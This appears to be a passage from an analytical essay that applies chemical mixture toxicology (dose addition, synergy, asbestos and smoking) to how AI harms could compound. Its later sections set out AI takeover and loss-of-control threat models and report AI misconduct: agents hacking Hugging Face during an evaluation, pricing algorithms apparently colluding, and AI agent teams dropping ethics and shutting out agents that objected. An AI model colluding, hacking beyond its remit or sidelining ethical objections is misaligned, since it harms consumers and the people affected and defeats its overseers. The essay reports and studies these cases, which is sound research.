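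*Considering the cumulative risk of mixtures of chemicals* (2012) explains that an index of 3 should concern regulators as much as if someone had taken in a single chemical at three times its limit. The index doesn't predict the overall effect on health, so a value of 3 doesn't mean three times as much liver disease. *Combined Exposure to Multiple Mycotoxins* (2022), on the poisons that moulds produce in food, warns that the index can exaggerate the risk when the limits are based on different harms. If one of the ten substances has a strict limit because it damages the kidneys, and harms the liver only at far higher doses, then 30% of its limit contributes much less than 0.3 to the risk of liver damage.

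A person with an index of 3 may also be in no danger, because limits for people are usually far below the doses that harm animals. To set these limits, regulators routinely divide the no-effect level in animals by 100, as *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) describes. If all ten limits were set this way, the ten exposures would add up to only 3% of one no-effect level. Reaching that level would take more than 300 substances, each at 30% of its limit. Separate limits with a margin this large could be safe for many mixtures.

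But the margin also has to allow for the possibility that people are more sensitive than laboratory animals, and that some people are more sensitive than others. *Dispelling urban myths* disputes the common assumption that the factor of 100 is cautious enough to protect against mixtures as well. If human sensitivity uses up most of the margin for some chemical, little remains to cover the other chemicals a person is exposed to.

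Whether mixtures do harm at permitted levels outside the laboratory is disputed. *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* (2021) accepts that the effects of chemicals with similar or linked modes of action can add up in laboratory conditions, but says there were no known reports of widely relevant harm from chance mixtures in which every chemical was below its regulatory threshold. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment that comes close to testing this. It combined 14 or 19 water pollutants, each at the concentration set by its environmental quality standard. The mixtures were toxic to microalgae, water fleas, and fish and frog embryos, so compliance with every standard did not make the water safe for those organisms. However, a real river may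 never contain that many pollutants at their full permitted concentrations, and the experiment doesn't establish harm to people.

### Ten small chances of catastrophe

Nobody has comparable measurements for AI, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are ten independent routes to an AI catastrophe, and ten agencies each limit one route to a 0.1% chance a year. By Bliss's formula, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%, in one year and 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, over 30 years. Each agency could still accurately report that its own route had only about a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe over those 30 years.

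The total depends on how the routes are correlated. If no two could occur in the same year, their chances would add up to 1%. If one event would set off all ten, and none could happen without it, the total would be 0.1%. In every other case, the total is between these figures. For example, half of each route's risk might come from a shared event that sets off all ten, such as an economic crisis that pushes every AI company to cut corners, while the other half was independent. The total would then be about 0.55% a year.

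Correlation therefore lowers the total in this calculation. Each route still has its 0.1% chance, but the bad outcomes fall in the same years, leaving more years with none. The effect is the opposite if a catastrophe requires many events at once. Suppose there are ten kinds of lesser emergency, each with a 10% chance in a given year, and a society can cope with four of them together but not five. If the emergencies are independent, the society fails in about 0.16% of years. If they always occur together, it fails in 10% of years, about sixty times as often. An agency that looked only at its own kind of emergency would report the same 10% in both cases.

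The 30-year figure also assumes that the risk stays the same every year. But part of the uncertainty may be about whether the danger exists at all, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all ten routes are impossible, and a 10% chance that together they carry a 10% risk every year. The total risk for the first year is still 1%, but over 30 years it is 9.6% instead of 26%, because it can never exceed the 10% chance that the danger is real. Forecasters therefore need to know which kind of uncertainty a yearly estimate reflects when they extend it over decades.

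A government could also start from the total risk it would accept and work backwards to a limit for each route. If that total were 1% over 30 years, the combined chance for all routes could be about 0.034% a year. With ten equal shares, each route would get about 0.0034%, or 1 in 30,000, which is thirty times stricter than the 0.1% that seemed safe. This method works however the routes are correlated, because the chance that at least one event happens is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. It fails if the government leaves a route off the list, or if an event on one route makes another more dangerous. It is also hard to see how an agency could show that it had met a target of 1 in 30,000, since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

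### Which AI harms might add up like doses?

Independent action applies to harms that could each cause a catastrophe on their own, such as a pandemic engineered with AI and a nuclear war started by a military AI system's mistake. Dose addition applies to harms that use up the same limited resource. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether one harm could replace another. Under dose addition, a society with fewer cyberattacks and a matching increase in hospital failures would be exactly as close to collapse as before.

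This might be true of the government that could cope with ten emergencies a year but faced twelve. Cyberattacks, hospital failures and unrest each used 40% of its capacity, so the hazard index is 1.2. Adding these shares makes sense if the same ministers, emergency staff and reserve funds deal with all three, but less so if different specialists handle each one, because riot police can't repair a hospital's software. In that case the index exaggerates the danger, as it does for chemicals whose limits are based on different harms.

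The shared endpoint of slower harms might be the loss of *response capacity*, a society's ability to notice a problem, agree on it and act in time. Like the four chemicals that disrupted male development, these harms can reach the same endpoint through different mechanisms. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree, surveillance can make them afraid to report what they have noticed, and frequent cyberattacks occupy the officials who would have to act.

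However, these examples affect different steps, and a response fails if any step fails. Suppose each weakened step still succeeds 90% of the time, and the failures are independent. All three steps then succeed 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. This is Bliss's formula, with a successful response in place of a surviving insect. Dose addition is more plausible for harms that weaken the same step. False news stories, faked recordings and AI-written comments passed off as public opinion could all reduce people's ability to agree on basic facts, and a society might tolerate more of one if it had less of the others.

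A regulator would treat small harms differently depending on whether they add up like doses or act independently. Suppose an electoral commission studies one campaign of AI-written propaganda and finds no effect on the vote. As with a no-effect level, the true effect may be zero or too small for the study to detect. If campaigns add up like doses, a hundred of them could change the vote even if the true effect of one is zero, because the first may have used up some of the public's resistance without changing any votes. If each campaign acts independently and its true effect is zero, a hundred of them will have no effect either.

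Adding up AI harms also risks counting the same harm twice. Chemists can tell substances apart by their molecules, so an index doesn't normally include one chemical under two names. Harms such as falling wages and concentrated wealth are harder to separate. If a company replaces its staff with AI and its owners keep the money that used to go on salaries, wages fall and wealth becomes more concentrated. An index that scored both in full would count some of that money twice.

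## How often is a mixture worse than its parts predict?

Dose addition and independent action both assume that the chemicals in a mixture don't alter one another's effects. Toxicologists can test this by calculating how much of a mixture should produce a given effect, then measuring how much actually does. If half the predicted amount produces the effect, the mixture shows twofold synergy.

A mixture twice as potent as predicted can do much more than twice the predicted harm. On the curve used earlier for eight equally potent substances, where doubling a small dose roughly quadruples the harm, such a mixture would harm about 31% of animals instead of the predicted 10%. The two largest reviews of the evidence count only deviations of more than twofold, because smaller ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between experiments.

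### Two counts of the experiments

Cedergreen collected experiments on pesticides, metals and antifoulants, chemicals in boat paint that stop algae and barnacles from growing on hulls. She used dose addition for the predictions and found synergy in 7% of 194 pairs of pesticides and 26% of 103 pairs of antifoulants. For metals she reports 3% of 21 pairs, which can't be exact, since one pair would be nearly 5%. Most of the remaining pairs came within a factor of two of the prediction, and a few were antagonistic.

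Synergy was much more common in antifoulant mixtures with three or four ingredients, occurring in 20 of 33 (61%). This is surprising because each ingredient in a larger mixture usually contributes a smaller share of the toxicity, so an interaction between any two should matter less. Only one of the 13 larger pesticide mixtures was synergistic. Cedergreen's explanation for the antifoulant result is that paint manufacturers probably select ingredients that strengthen one another. The 20 synergistic mixtures also overlap heavily, as 17 contained copper or the herbicide irgarol together with one of two closely related fungicides. Since nobody selects the chemicals that mix in a river, the 61% is a poor guide to how often chance mixtures are synergistic.

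Martin and colleagues reviewed a wider set of 1,220 experiments. The original researchers had claimed synergy in 24% of them and antagonism in 19%. Altogether, 557 experiments seemed to show some interaction, and 388 of these had enough data for Martin and colleagues to redo the calculation. In 252 of the 388, the mixture was within a factor of two of what dose addition predicts. Another 58 were antagonistic and 78 were synergistic.

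Those 78 are 20% of the experiments that Martin and colleagues rechecked, but only 6% of the whole collection. The 6% figure is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it may be too low because 169 apparent interactions lacked the data for a recheck. If all of them were really synergistic, the share would rise to 20%. Martin and colleagues also had to leave out cases like piperonyl butoxide, where one ingredient has no such effect by itself. But when a publication reported several suitable results for a mixture, they used the one furthest from the prediction, which pushes the count up.

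The count also depends on the cutoff for calling a mixture additive. Some toxicologists require it to fall within about 25% of the prediction, and only 19% of the 388 would meet that standard. Martin and colleagues rejected it because official test guidelines can accept a variation of 30% within or between laboratories. The choice of formula matters too. For 34 mixtures whose original researchers had used independent action, Martin and colleagues counted 21 cases of synergy by that formula but only 8 by dose addition, even though the mixtures' effects on organisms were the same.

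### How one poison disables the defence against another

Cedergreen gathered 73 known cases of synergistic pesticide mixtures from 36 studies. Sixty-nine of them (95%) contained an azole fungicide or a *cholinesterase inhibitor*, an insecticide that blocks an enzyme that nerves need, compared with only 48% of the additive mixtures. Both groups of chemicals can interfere with how an animal breaks down other poisons.

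Animals use enzymes called P450 monooxygenases to alter many fat-soluble poisons, which other enzymes may process further before the animal excretes them. Azole fungicides block many P450 enzymes. Even an azole that doesn't attack the nerves can therefore make a pyrethroid, an insecticide that does, more harmful to a bee. The bee breaks down the pyrethroid more slowly, so more of it reaches the nerves.

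Organophosphates, one family of cholinesterase inhibitors, can also block esterases, enzymes that help to break down pyrethroids and other organophosphates. Two insecticides with the same target can therefore be synergistic, even though they look like ideal candidates for dose addition, because one slows the removal of the other as well as adding to the poisoning itself.

Sometimes the body's system for breaking down chemicals makes them more toxic. Certain organophosphates do little until P450 enzymes convert them into a more active form, and the weedkiller atrazine causes some animals to produce more of these enzymes. Cedergreen describes an experiment on midge larvae in which atrazine made the organophosphate chlorpyrifos about four times as toxic. Faster conversion accounted for most of this increase. Atrazine also caused the larvae to absorb 40% more chlorpyrifos, but that was far too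 little to explain the result.

A chemical that blocks P450 enzymes can make one mixture more dangerous and another less dangerous. The effect can also reverse with the dose. High doses of azoles make pyrethroids more toxic, but low doses have protected bees against them, perhaps because small amounts stimulate the enzymes that larger amounts block. A regulator who knew only that two chemicals interact would not know whether to tighten or relax the limit.

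Knowing the mechanism makes the search for synergy much easier. A hundred chemicals form 4,950 pairs, too many for anyone to test properly, but Cedergreen suggests screening chemicals for their ability to inhibit these enzymes, which would take only a hundred tests. (In a society, the counterpart of such a chemical would be a harm that reduces response capacity.)

Screening would still miss some cases. Martin and colleagues list a pair of organophosphates that blocked a housefly enzyme at a fiftieth of the predicted concentration. P450 enzymes can't explain this result, because the purified preparation contained none. The most extreme example in their list is a mixture of five parabens that blocked a hormone receptor in hamster cells at a hundredth of the predicted concentration. Nobody knows why, and other researchers who tested mixtures containing parabens in similar systems found no departure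 from additivity. Because the paraben result is both extreme and unexplained, it is probably wise to wait for someone to repeat it.

### Asbestos and smoking

The best-known human example is lung cancer in asbestos workers who smoked. In *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (1979), Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman compared insulation workers in the United States and Canada with other working men.

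| Group | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos work, non-smokers | 11.3 | 1 |
| Asbestos work, non-smokers | 58.4 | 5.2 |
| No asbestos work, smokers | 122.6 | 10.9 |
| Asbestos work, smokers | 601.6 | 53.2 |

Asbestos alone added 47 deaths per 100,000 men to the 11 that occurred anyway, and smoking alone added 111. If the two had worked separately, men with both exposures should have died at a rate of about 170 per 100,000, or 15 times the rate in men with neither. (Bliss's formula gives almost the same answer, because each risk is small in any one year.) The real rate was three and a half times that. It was close to the result of multiplying the two relative risks, which is 56 times the rate in men with neither exposure.

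Among men exposed to asbestos, it killed 47 per 100,000 non-smokers a year and 479 per 100,000 smokers, about ten times as many. An official who judged asbestos by its effect on non-smokers would have badly underestimated the danger to most insulation workers, because most of them smoked.

The interaction also increased the benefit of preventing either exposure. At these rates, insulators who smoked would have had about 90% fewer lung cancer deaths if they had never smoked, and about 80% fewer if they had never worked with asbestos. The percentages total more than 100% because many of the deaths required both exposures, so preventing either one would have prevented them. A separate rule for one exposure can therefore do a lot of good, provided that whoever sets it knows how much harm is at stake.

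Later estimates are smaller. In *Asbestos, Asbestosis, Smoking, and Lung Cancer* (2013), Markowitz, Levin and colleagues studied North American insulators again and separated those with asbestosis, the lung scarring that heavy exposure causes. Insulators who smoked but had no scarring had 14.4 times the risk of unexposed non-smokers, close to the 12.9 expected if the two risks simply added. Those who smoked and had scarring had 36.8 times the risk, more than double the 16.7 expected from addition. In *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015), Ngamwong and colleagues pooled the results of many studies. In studies that compared patients with healthy people, the pooled estimate for smokers exposed to asbestos was 8.7 times the risk of unexposed non-smokers, against about 6.4 expected from addition. In studies that followed workers over time, it was 8.9 against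 8.1.

Later studies have also found that asbestos and smoking together are worse than their separate effects predict, but the size of the interaction seems to vary a lot, and the heavily exposed insulators in the 1979 study are near the top of the range. Their relative risk of 5.2 for asbestos alone is also uncertain because it is based on a small number of deaths among non-smokers. All these figures are ratios of people's risk of getting lung cancer or dying of it, while the twofold threshold in the chemical reviews is a ratio of doses, so they can't be compared directly.

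Researchers have proposed several reasons for the interaction between smoking and asbestos. One is that smoke damages the tiny hairs that sweep dust out of the airways, so more asbestos fibres stay in the lungs. If this is right, it is another case of one harm weakening the defence against a second, though it may explain only part of the interaction.

### Does synergy happen at everyday doses?

Most experiments that found synergy used far more of each chemical than people or wildlife usually encounter. According to Cedergreen, these experiments typically use concentrations from high micrograms to milligrams per litre, while environmental monitoring mostly finds low micrograms or much less. She thinks most synergists probably stop having an effect below some threshold. An animal with plenty of working enzymes might be little affected by losing a few.

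The evidence for such a threshold is mixed. In one test, piperonyl butoxide from mosquito spraying did not make a pyrethroid more toxic to a water-dwelling crustacean. In another, it increased pyrethroid toxicity at concentrations as low as 25 micrograms per litre.

Cedergreen therefore recommends dealing with the chemicals' additive effects before their interactions. She points out that when one chemical makes another four times as potent, the result is the same as adding three more chemicals of similar strength. Rivers contain many pollutants, so three extra chemicals are probably more common than a fourfold interaction.

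This comparison works when a synergist strengthens a single chemical, but a substance that disables a general defence could strengthen several. Suppose ten chemicals each contribute one unit of toxicity, and an eleventh slows the breakdown of all of them enough to make each four times as potent. The total rises from 10 units to 40, the same increase as adding thirty more chemicals of one unit each. Only measurement can show whether this happens at everyday concentrations, but the possibility is a reason to look hardest at chemicals that interfere with defences.

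At least one mixture is a good candidate for synergy at realistic concentrations. In tests on water fleas, the azole fungicide prochloraz and the pyrethroid esfenvalerate together took effect at about a seventh of the predicted concentration, and at about a thirtieth under field conditions. Martin and colleagues list these results and describe the concentrations as environmentally relevant. Cedergreen helped run the tests two years before her review concluded that synergy was probably of minor importance in nature. Her conclusion is compatible with the test results, because synergy can occur in one pair of chemicals and still be rare overall.

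There is much less evidence for mammals. Martin and colleagues found no new low-dose experiments on live animals that established synergy, beyond those in an earlier review where the synergy never exceeded a factor of four. The only strong synergy they list from live mammals comes from the experiment on rats with four chemicals that disrupt male development. Malformations of the penis appeared at a quarter of the predicted dose, while milder signs of disruption in the same animals followed dose addition. So a mixture can be synergistic for one endpoint and additive for another. The lowest doses in that experiment did not noticeably increase malformations, which suggests that the synergy appeared only at higher doses.

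Some recent claims of synergy are poorly supported by the sources they cite. Domingo and Nadal (2026), in *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, accept that true synergy is uncommon and that most evidence at realistic doses points to addition. But they also say that Kortenkamp demonstrated synergy between PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, and other hormone disruptors at levels found in people. For this they cite an invited commentary on how useful it is to know a chemical's mode of action, which is weak support for a claim that synergy was demonstrated. They also credit Cedergreen with finding synergy between organophosphates and fungicides at concentrations measured in farm workers, but her review contains no data on farm workers, and she stresses that most synergy experiments used high concentrations.

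A better source is *Cytotoxic and Synergistic Effects of Environmentally Relevant Binary Pollutant Mixtures* (2026), which reports an experiment on human white blood cells. Some pairs of pollutants killed more cells than expected at low nanomolar concentrations, similar to those other researchers have found in human blood plasma. The clearest cases were bisphenol A with dibutyl phthalate, which makes plastics flexible, and bisphenol A with BADGE, which is used in food can coatings. Some statistically significant interactions were too small to matter toxicologically.

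These results show that synergy is possible at realistic concentrations, at least in cultured cells. But a single type of cell lacks most of the body's means of breaking down and excreting chemicals, so the effect in a person could be smaller or larger. *The “EU chemicals strategy for sustainability” questions regulatory toxicology* had already criticised much of the evidence for additive effects for coming from cell tests that nobody has standardised or independently validated. The criticism applies equally to evidence for synergy. According to González Combarros and colleagues, the evidence so far supports dose addition as a cautious predictor at low doses, more likely to overstate toxicity than to understate it.

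### Is one mixture in twenty rare?

Olwenn Martin, who led the review of 1,220 experiments, later questioned how much to conclude from such counts, because the tested mixtures may not resemble the ones people encounter. The Food Packaging Forum's *Synergistic interaction in real life mixtures might not be so rare*, which summarises her 2023 article, reports that eight reviews over thirty years found synergy of more than twofold in about 5% of mixtures.

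In Martin and colleagues' collection, 62% of the experiments combined only two chemicals, and just 6.3% examined effects at environmentally relevant levels. Most used cheap tests with easily measured results, such as whether an animal died. Few examined cancer, the immune system or the nervous system. Three-quarters of the cancer experiments reported synergy, but there were too few to conclude much from that fraction. It may also be inflated, because researchers are more likely to pay for an expensive test when they suspect synergy.

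The experiments also provide very little evidence about whether an early exposure leaves an animal more vulnerable to a later one. Researchers gave the chemicals one after another in only 0.25% of the experiments, about three in all, and together in almost all the rest.

It is hard to say whether these gaps make the 5% too high or too low. Researchers often choose a pair because they suspect synergy, which makes synergy look more common than it is. They also tend to use hardy laboratory species, which Cedergreen thinks may make synergy look milder. The Royal Society's *Chemical mixtures in aquatic environments* (2025) says that most mixtures behave additively, but that estimates of how often synergy occurs rest on incomplete data, particularly for realistic conditions.

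Even if the 5% figure is right, it describes laboratory mixtures, most of them pairs, whereas a person takes in many chemicals. Twenty chemicals form 190 pairs, so if one pair in twenty were synergistic, a person exposed to all twenty chemicals would be exposed to nine or ten synergistic pairs. Many people can therefore be exposed to synergistic pairs even if such pairs are rare. This isn't an estimate of danger, because most of those pairs might do nothing at the doses involved, and some would probably share an ingredient.

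Studies of people may not soon show how often mixtures are worse than their parts predict. *Exposome* studies try to measure all of a person's environmental exposures and relate them to health. *Relevance and challenges of exposome studies for environmental health research* (2026) argues that such studies are unlikely to discover true synergy unless they include more than about 100,000 people with very accurately measured exposures, or begin with a strong suspicion about particular combinations. Asbestos and smoking met the second condition, and both were large exposures that researchers could record by asking people about their jobs and smoking. A weaker interaction between trace amounts of two pollutants could affect many people without showing up in any study of ordinary size.

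The two readings of this record lead to fairly similar advice for regulators. Cedergreen would start by adding up exposures and take special precautions with the groups of chemicals known to cause synergy. Martin and colleagues also recommend dose addition as the default, but put more weight on a watch list that would include combinations of triazine, azole and pyrethroid pesticides, some hormone disruptors, and cadmium with nickel or chromium. A chemical that nobody has tested in combination is the harder problem, because regulators can't infer from its absence from the list that it is safe.

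## How could AI harms make one another worse?

Bales thinks some AI harms could weaken a society's defences against everything else, as azole fungicides weaken a bee's. He calls the resulting cluster of crises a *polycrisis*.

### Bales's polycrisis model

The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm (HARMS), these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would have done alone (INTERACTION), and the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe (CATASTROPHE). Bales's model also covers cases where the harms would have added up to a catastrophe without interacting, though he concentrates on cases where the interactions matter a lot.

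Bales's model depends on several assumptions about the coming decades. No single actor dominates the world, so governments and companies can still check one another. Change is fast enough to cause harm but slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI. AI agents, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, don't pursue their goals without limit. AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and scientific research. The model therefore starts from a fairly familiar world, without the sudden takeover that most discussions of AI catastrophe involve. Anyone who expects rapid recursive self-improvement will reject the assumption about pace.

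HARMS is the easiest claim to accept, and events have strengthened it. Bales's paper, finished in February 2025, described the hacking skills of language models as rudimentary, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Bales defends INTERACTION by looking for harms that reduce response capacity, since a society that has lost it will cope worse with everything else. This avoids having to go through all 21 pairs of the seven harms he discusses. He describes four ways in which AI harms could reduce response capacity.

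AI could break the social contract by increasing unemployment and inequality. Bales draws on Peter Turchin, who studies instability in past societies, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, to avoid falling behind and to get a share of its power. Many of them fail, and some conclude that they would do better to overthrow the elite. They find supporters among people alienated by inequality, and the resulting conflict weakens the state.

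AI harms could also exhaust institutions. Every cyberattack or weapons scare uses up staff, money and attention, even if the authorities handle it well. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. A toxicologist would probably call this dose addition, as with the government that has room for only ten emergencies a year. But Bales adds that a series of disasters can cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions work less well. That would be a true interaction, because past emergencies would reduce the number the government could handle in future.

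If AI makes the rich richer, their wealth may insulate them from the damage done by other AI harms. The failure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and riots matter less to someone in a gated community. The people with the most power to act would then notice less of the damage and have less reason to address it.

AI could degrade public knowledge. Disinformation can give people false beliefs and make them distrust accurate sources. Even without disinformation, AI is changing society so quickly that it is hard to stay informed. People who can't agree on what is happening are unlikely to agree on a response.

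These effects could form loops. Disinformation might make a society function worse and so raise unemployment, which could alienate more people and make them more receptive to disinformation. The total harm from such a loop can still be limited. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the original harm, but if each adds 90% as much, it approaches ten times the original. Bales is most worried about loops that weaken slowly or not at all.

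He then describes three routes from a polycrisis to a catastrophe. The routes don't have to meet his assumptions, which were only about how things start.

AI harms could combine to produce an extreme concentration of power. Unequal access to AI could enrich a few people, companies or countries. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could then help them keep control, and weakened institutions might fail to stop them. If this lasted long enough, humanity might survive but permanently lose the chance of a good future.

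Systemic loss of control happens without any person or AI system seizing power. Companies and governments delegate more and more decisions to AI because those that don't will lose to competitors. The AI systems then promote the narrow interests of whoever deployed them, or aim at whatever is easy to measure, such as GDP instead of wellbeing. People may dislike the results but be unable to change them, since any group that stops using AI while others continue falls behind.

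Lastly, Bales thinks an AI takeover would be easier in a society already in crisis, though he offers no new argument that AI systems will seek power. In such a society, AI systems may hold much of the power, so a less capable system could succeed, and people would be slower to recognise the danger and organise against it. If he is right, rules against visible harms would also somewhat reduce the risk of takeover.

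These routes show a problem with treating response capacity as a single quantity. INTERACTION depends on harms that weaken states, while a lasting dictatorship would need a strong state. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Both are possible, but a regulator who measured only how well a state handles emergencies could overlook the danger of a dictatorship that is very good at stopping cyberattacks and has no intention of giving up power.

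Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study. He compares this to NASA studying how a mission might fail without having to show that it will. He deliberately leaves out most of what could go well. AI might strengthen cyberdefence more than cyberattacks, help people detect disinformation, or make governments more capable. A crisis might also make people more wary of a takeover, though he doubts that this would outweigh the damage to their ability to respond. Leaving out most of the benefits is reasonable when looking for ways to fail, but it means we can't use the model to judge whether AI will lower response capacity on balance, which a regulator would need to know.

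### Counting only a harm's direct damage

The following numbers are invented. Suppose harm A is a wave of disinformation with a 10% chance of destroying a society's response capacity, and harm B is a pandemic. If response capacity holds, there is a 1% chance that B turns into a catastrophe. If A has destroyed it, the chance is 20%. The total chance of catastrophe is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029$$

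or 2.9%. A rule that halved the chance of A would reduce this to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 1.95%. That is about a third lower, although the rule does nothing about pandemics.

Now suppose a different agency regulates each harm. The disinformation agency correctly reports that disinformation alone can't cause a catastrophe. The pandemic agency assumes a working government and reports a risk of 1%. About two-thirds of the real risk appears in neither report.

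This can lead an agency to reject a rule that is worth having. Suppose A would also do $10 billion of direct damage, and the rule that halves its chance costs $2 billion. An agency that counts only direct damage would expect the rule to save $500 million, and so would reject it. But the rule also cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.95 percentage points. The rule is worth its cost if a catastrophe would be worse than a loss of about $158 billion, as human extinction surely would be.

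Halving both of B's probabilities would lower the total further than controlling A would, to 1.45%, so the better use of money depends on what each measure costs. It also depends on how much worse A makes B. If the 20% were 2%, the total would be 1.1%, and halving the chance of A would lower it only to 1.05%. The case for controlling A depends largely on the 20% figure, which is the hardest to estimate.

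The calculation also assumes that A causes B to be more dangerous. Suppose instead that incompetent governments both let disinformation spread and handle pandemics badly, and that disinformation itself has no effect on pandemics. Disinformation and badly handled pandemics would still tend to occur together. But a rule that halved disinformation would leave the risk of catastrophe at 2.9%, because the governments would be as incompetent as before.

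### Spreading failures and common causes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar distinction for failures of essential services. A failure spreads when one service disrupts another, as when a blackout shuts down a hospital. Failures have a common cause when the same weakness brings down several services without any of them affecting the others. For example, a hospital and a power company that rely on the same AI model could both fail on the same day because of a flaw in that model.

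Someone who knew only that the hospital and the power company had both failed that day couldn't tell whether a blackout or a shared software flaw had stopped the hospital, but the remedies differ. A backup generator protects the hospital only from the blackout, and using a different AI model from the power company's protects it only from the shared flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the number of backups matters less than what they all depend on. If the same AI model controls the generator and the grid, for example, the generator may fail just when the hospital needs it.

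They also correct a common overstatement, that the risks of connected systems can't be added. If $L_i$ is the loss in one sector, measured on a common scale and without counting anything twice, then

$$E\left[\sum_i L_i\right] = \sum_i E[L_i]$$

The expected total loss equals the sum of the expected losses, whether or not the failures tend to coincide. But it is a mistake to measure each loss in isolation and assume that it stays the same when other failures occur.

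Suppose power failures and communications failures each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and each costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, however often they coincide. But suppose a power failure costs $20 billion when communications are also down, because repair crews can't coordinate. The expected loss then rises to $2.1 billion if the two failures are independent, and to $3 billion if they always happen together. An agency that had only seen power failures while communications were working would estimate $2 billion in both cases.

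Shared AI models are one possible common cause of harms, as when a bank buys its credit model from the same supplier as most of its competitors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the theory of such markets, including a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that each lender may do best by adopting the same scoring rule, while society would be better off with less accurate rules whose mistakes differed. Suppose every available model wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If five banks use models with independent errors, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 1 in 100,000. If they share a model, it is 1 in 10, even though each bank's decisions are as accurate as before. Peng and Garg later found that a shared model can also help applicants identify viable matches.

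Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The models may have learned from much of the same text, and companies may train them towards similar ideas of a helpful answer. The outcomes of some questions may also have been in their training data.

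Those correlations are less striking than they seem, because any two forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose half the questions turn out to be "yes", and two models guess at random, independently of each other, with forecasts that vary around 50% by a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. Real models do better than guessing, so it would be fairer to compare them with equally skilled forecasters who had learned from different material. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. It also depends on which models and questions the researcher chooses. A regulator worried about common causes would therefore learn more from finding out which services use the same model than from these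 correlations.

### When AI agents interact

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents to see whether its crises make one another worse, which they can't do with a society. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways such groups fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

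In one experiment, researchers trained one AI driver on American rules, under which cars move to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, so testing each driver among others trained the same way might not have revealed the problem.

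Another of their experiments shows how small errors add up. They had an AI model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and checked after each rewrite whether a model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was roughly even, each rewrite destroyed only about 6% of what was left, a loss that an editor comparing each version only with the previous one might well accept.

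Hammond and colleagues also cite a study of conflict over shared resources. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in games where several agents fished in the same lake, grazed animals on the same pasture or polluted the same environment. An agent that takes more does better for a while, but if every agent does so, the resource collapses. Even with the best model, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

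These experiments used models several generations old, such as GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become less common as AI improves. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are the problem and greater ability may make the outcome worse.

The best example from outside the laboratory involves much simpler software. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjusted prices using data such as past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. Assad and colleagues found that adoption increased margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. If so, drivers paid more because of how the algorithms responded to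 one another, and a regulator examining one station's software might have seen only a program reacting sensibly to the market.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a team of AI agents behaves as ethically as a single agent. They gave 12 tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, either as a single agent or as a team whose members had different roles. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, the agents wrote software that recommended news or decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In every task, the agents could serve the business better by acting less ethically.

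The teams met business goals better than single agents but scored lower on ethics. In the consulting tasks, Shen and colleagues measured ethics by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles. On a sample of 74 proposals, an AI grader gave single agents an average of 0.85 out of 1 and teams 0.42. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused more of the tasks, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference.

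Records of the agents' conversations suggest why. A manager divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered whether the whole plan was ethical. Some agents did object, but others ignored them and left them out of later emails. A team of copies of one AI model can thus behave differently from a single copy, whereas under dose addition, mixing a chemical with itself just makes a larger dose.

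The effect varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the OpenAI models they tested. So better training of individual models can remove most of the problem in some tasks without reducing it in others, and tests of single models can miss how several models behave together.

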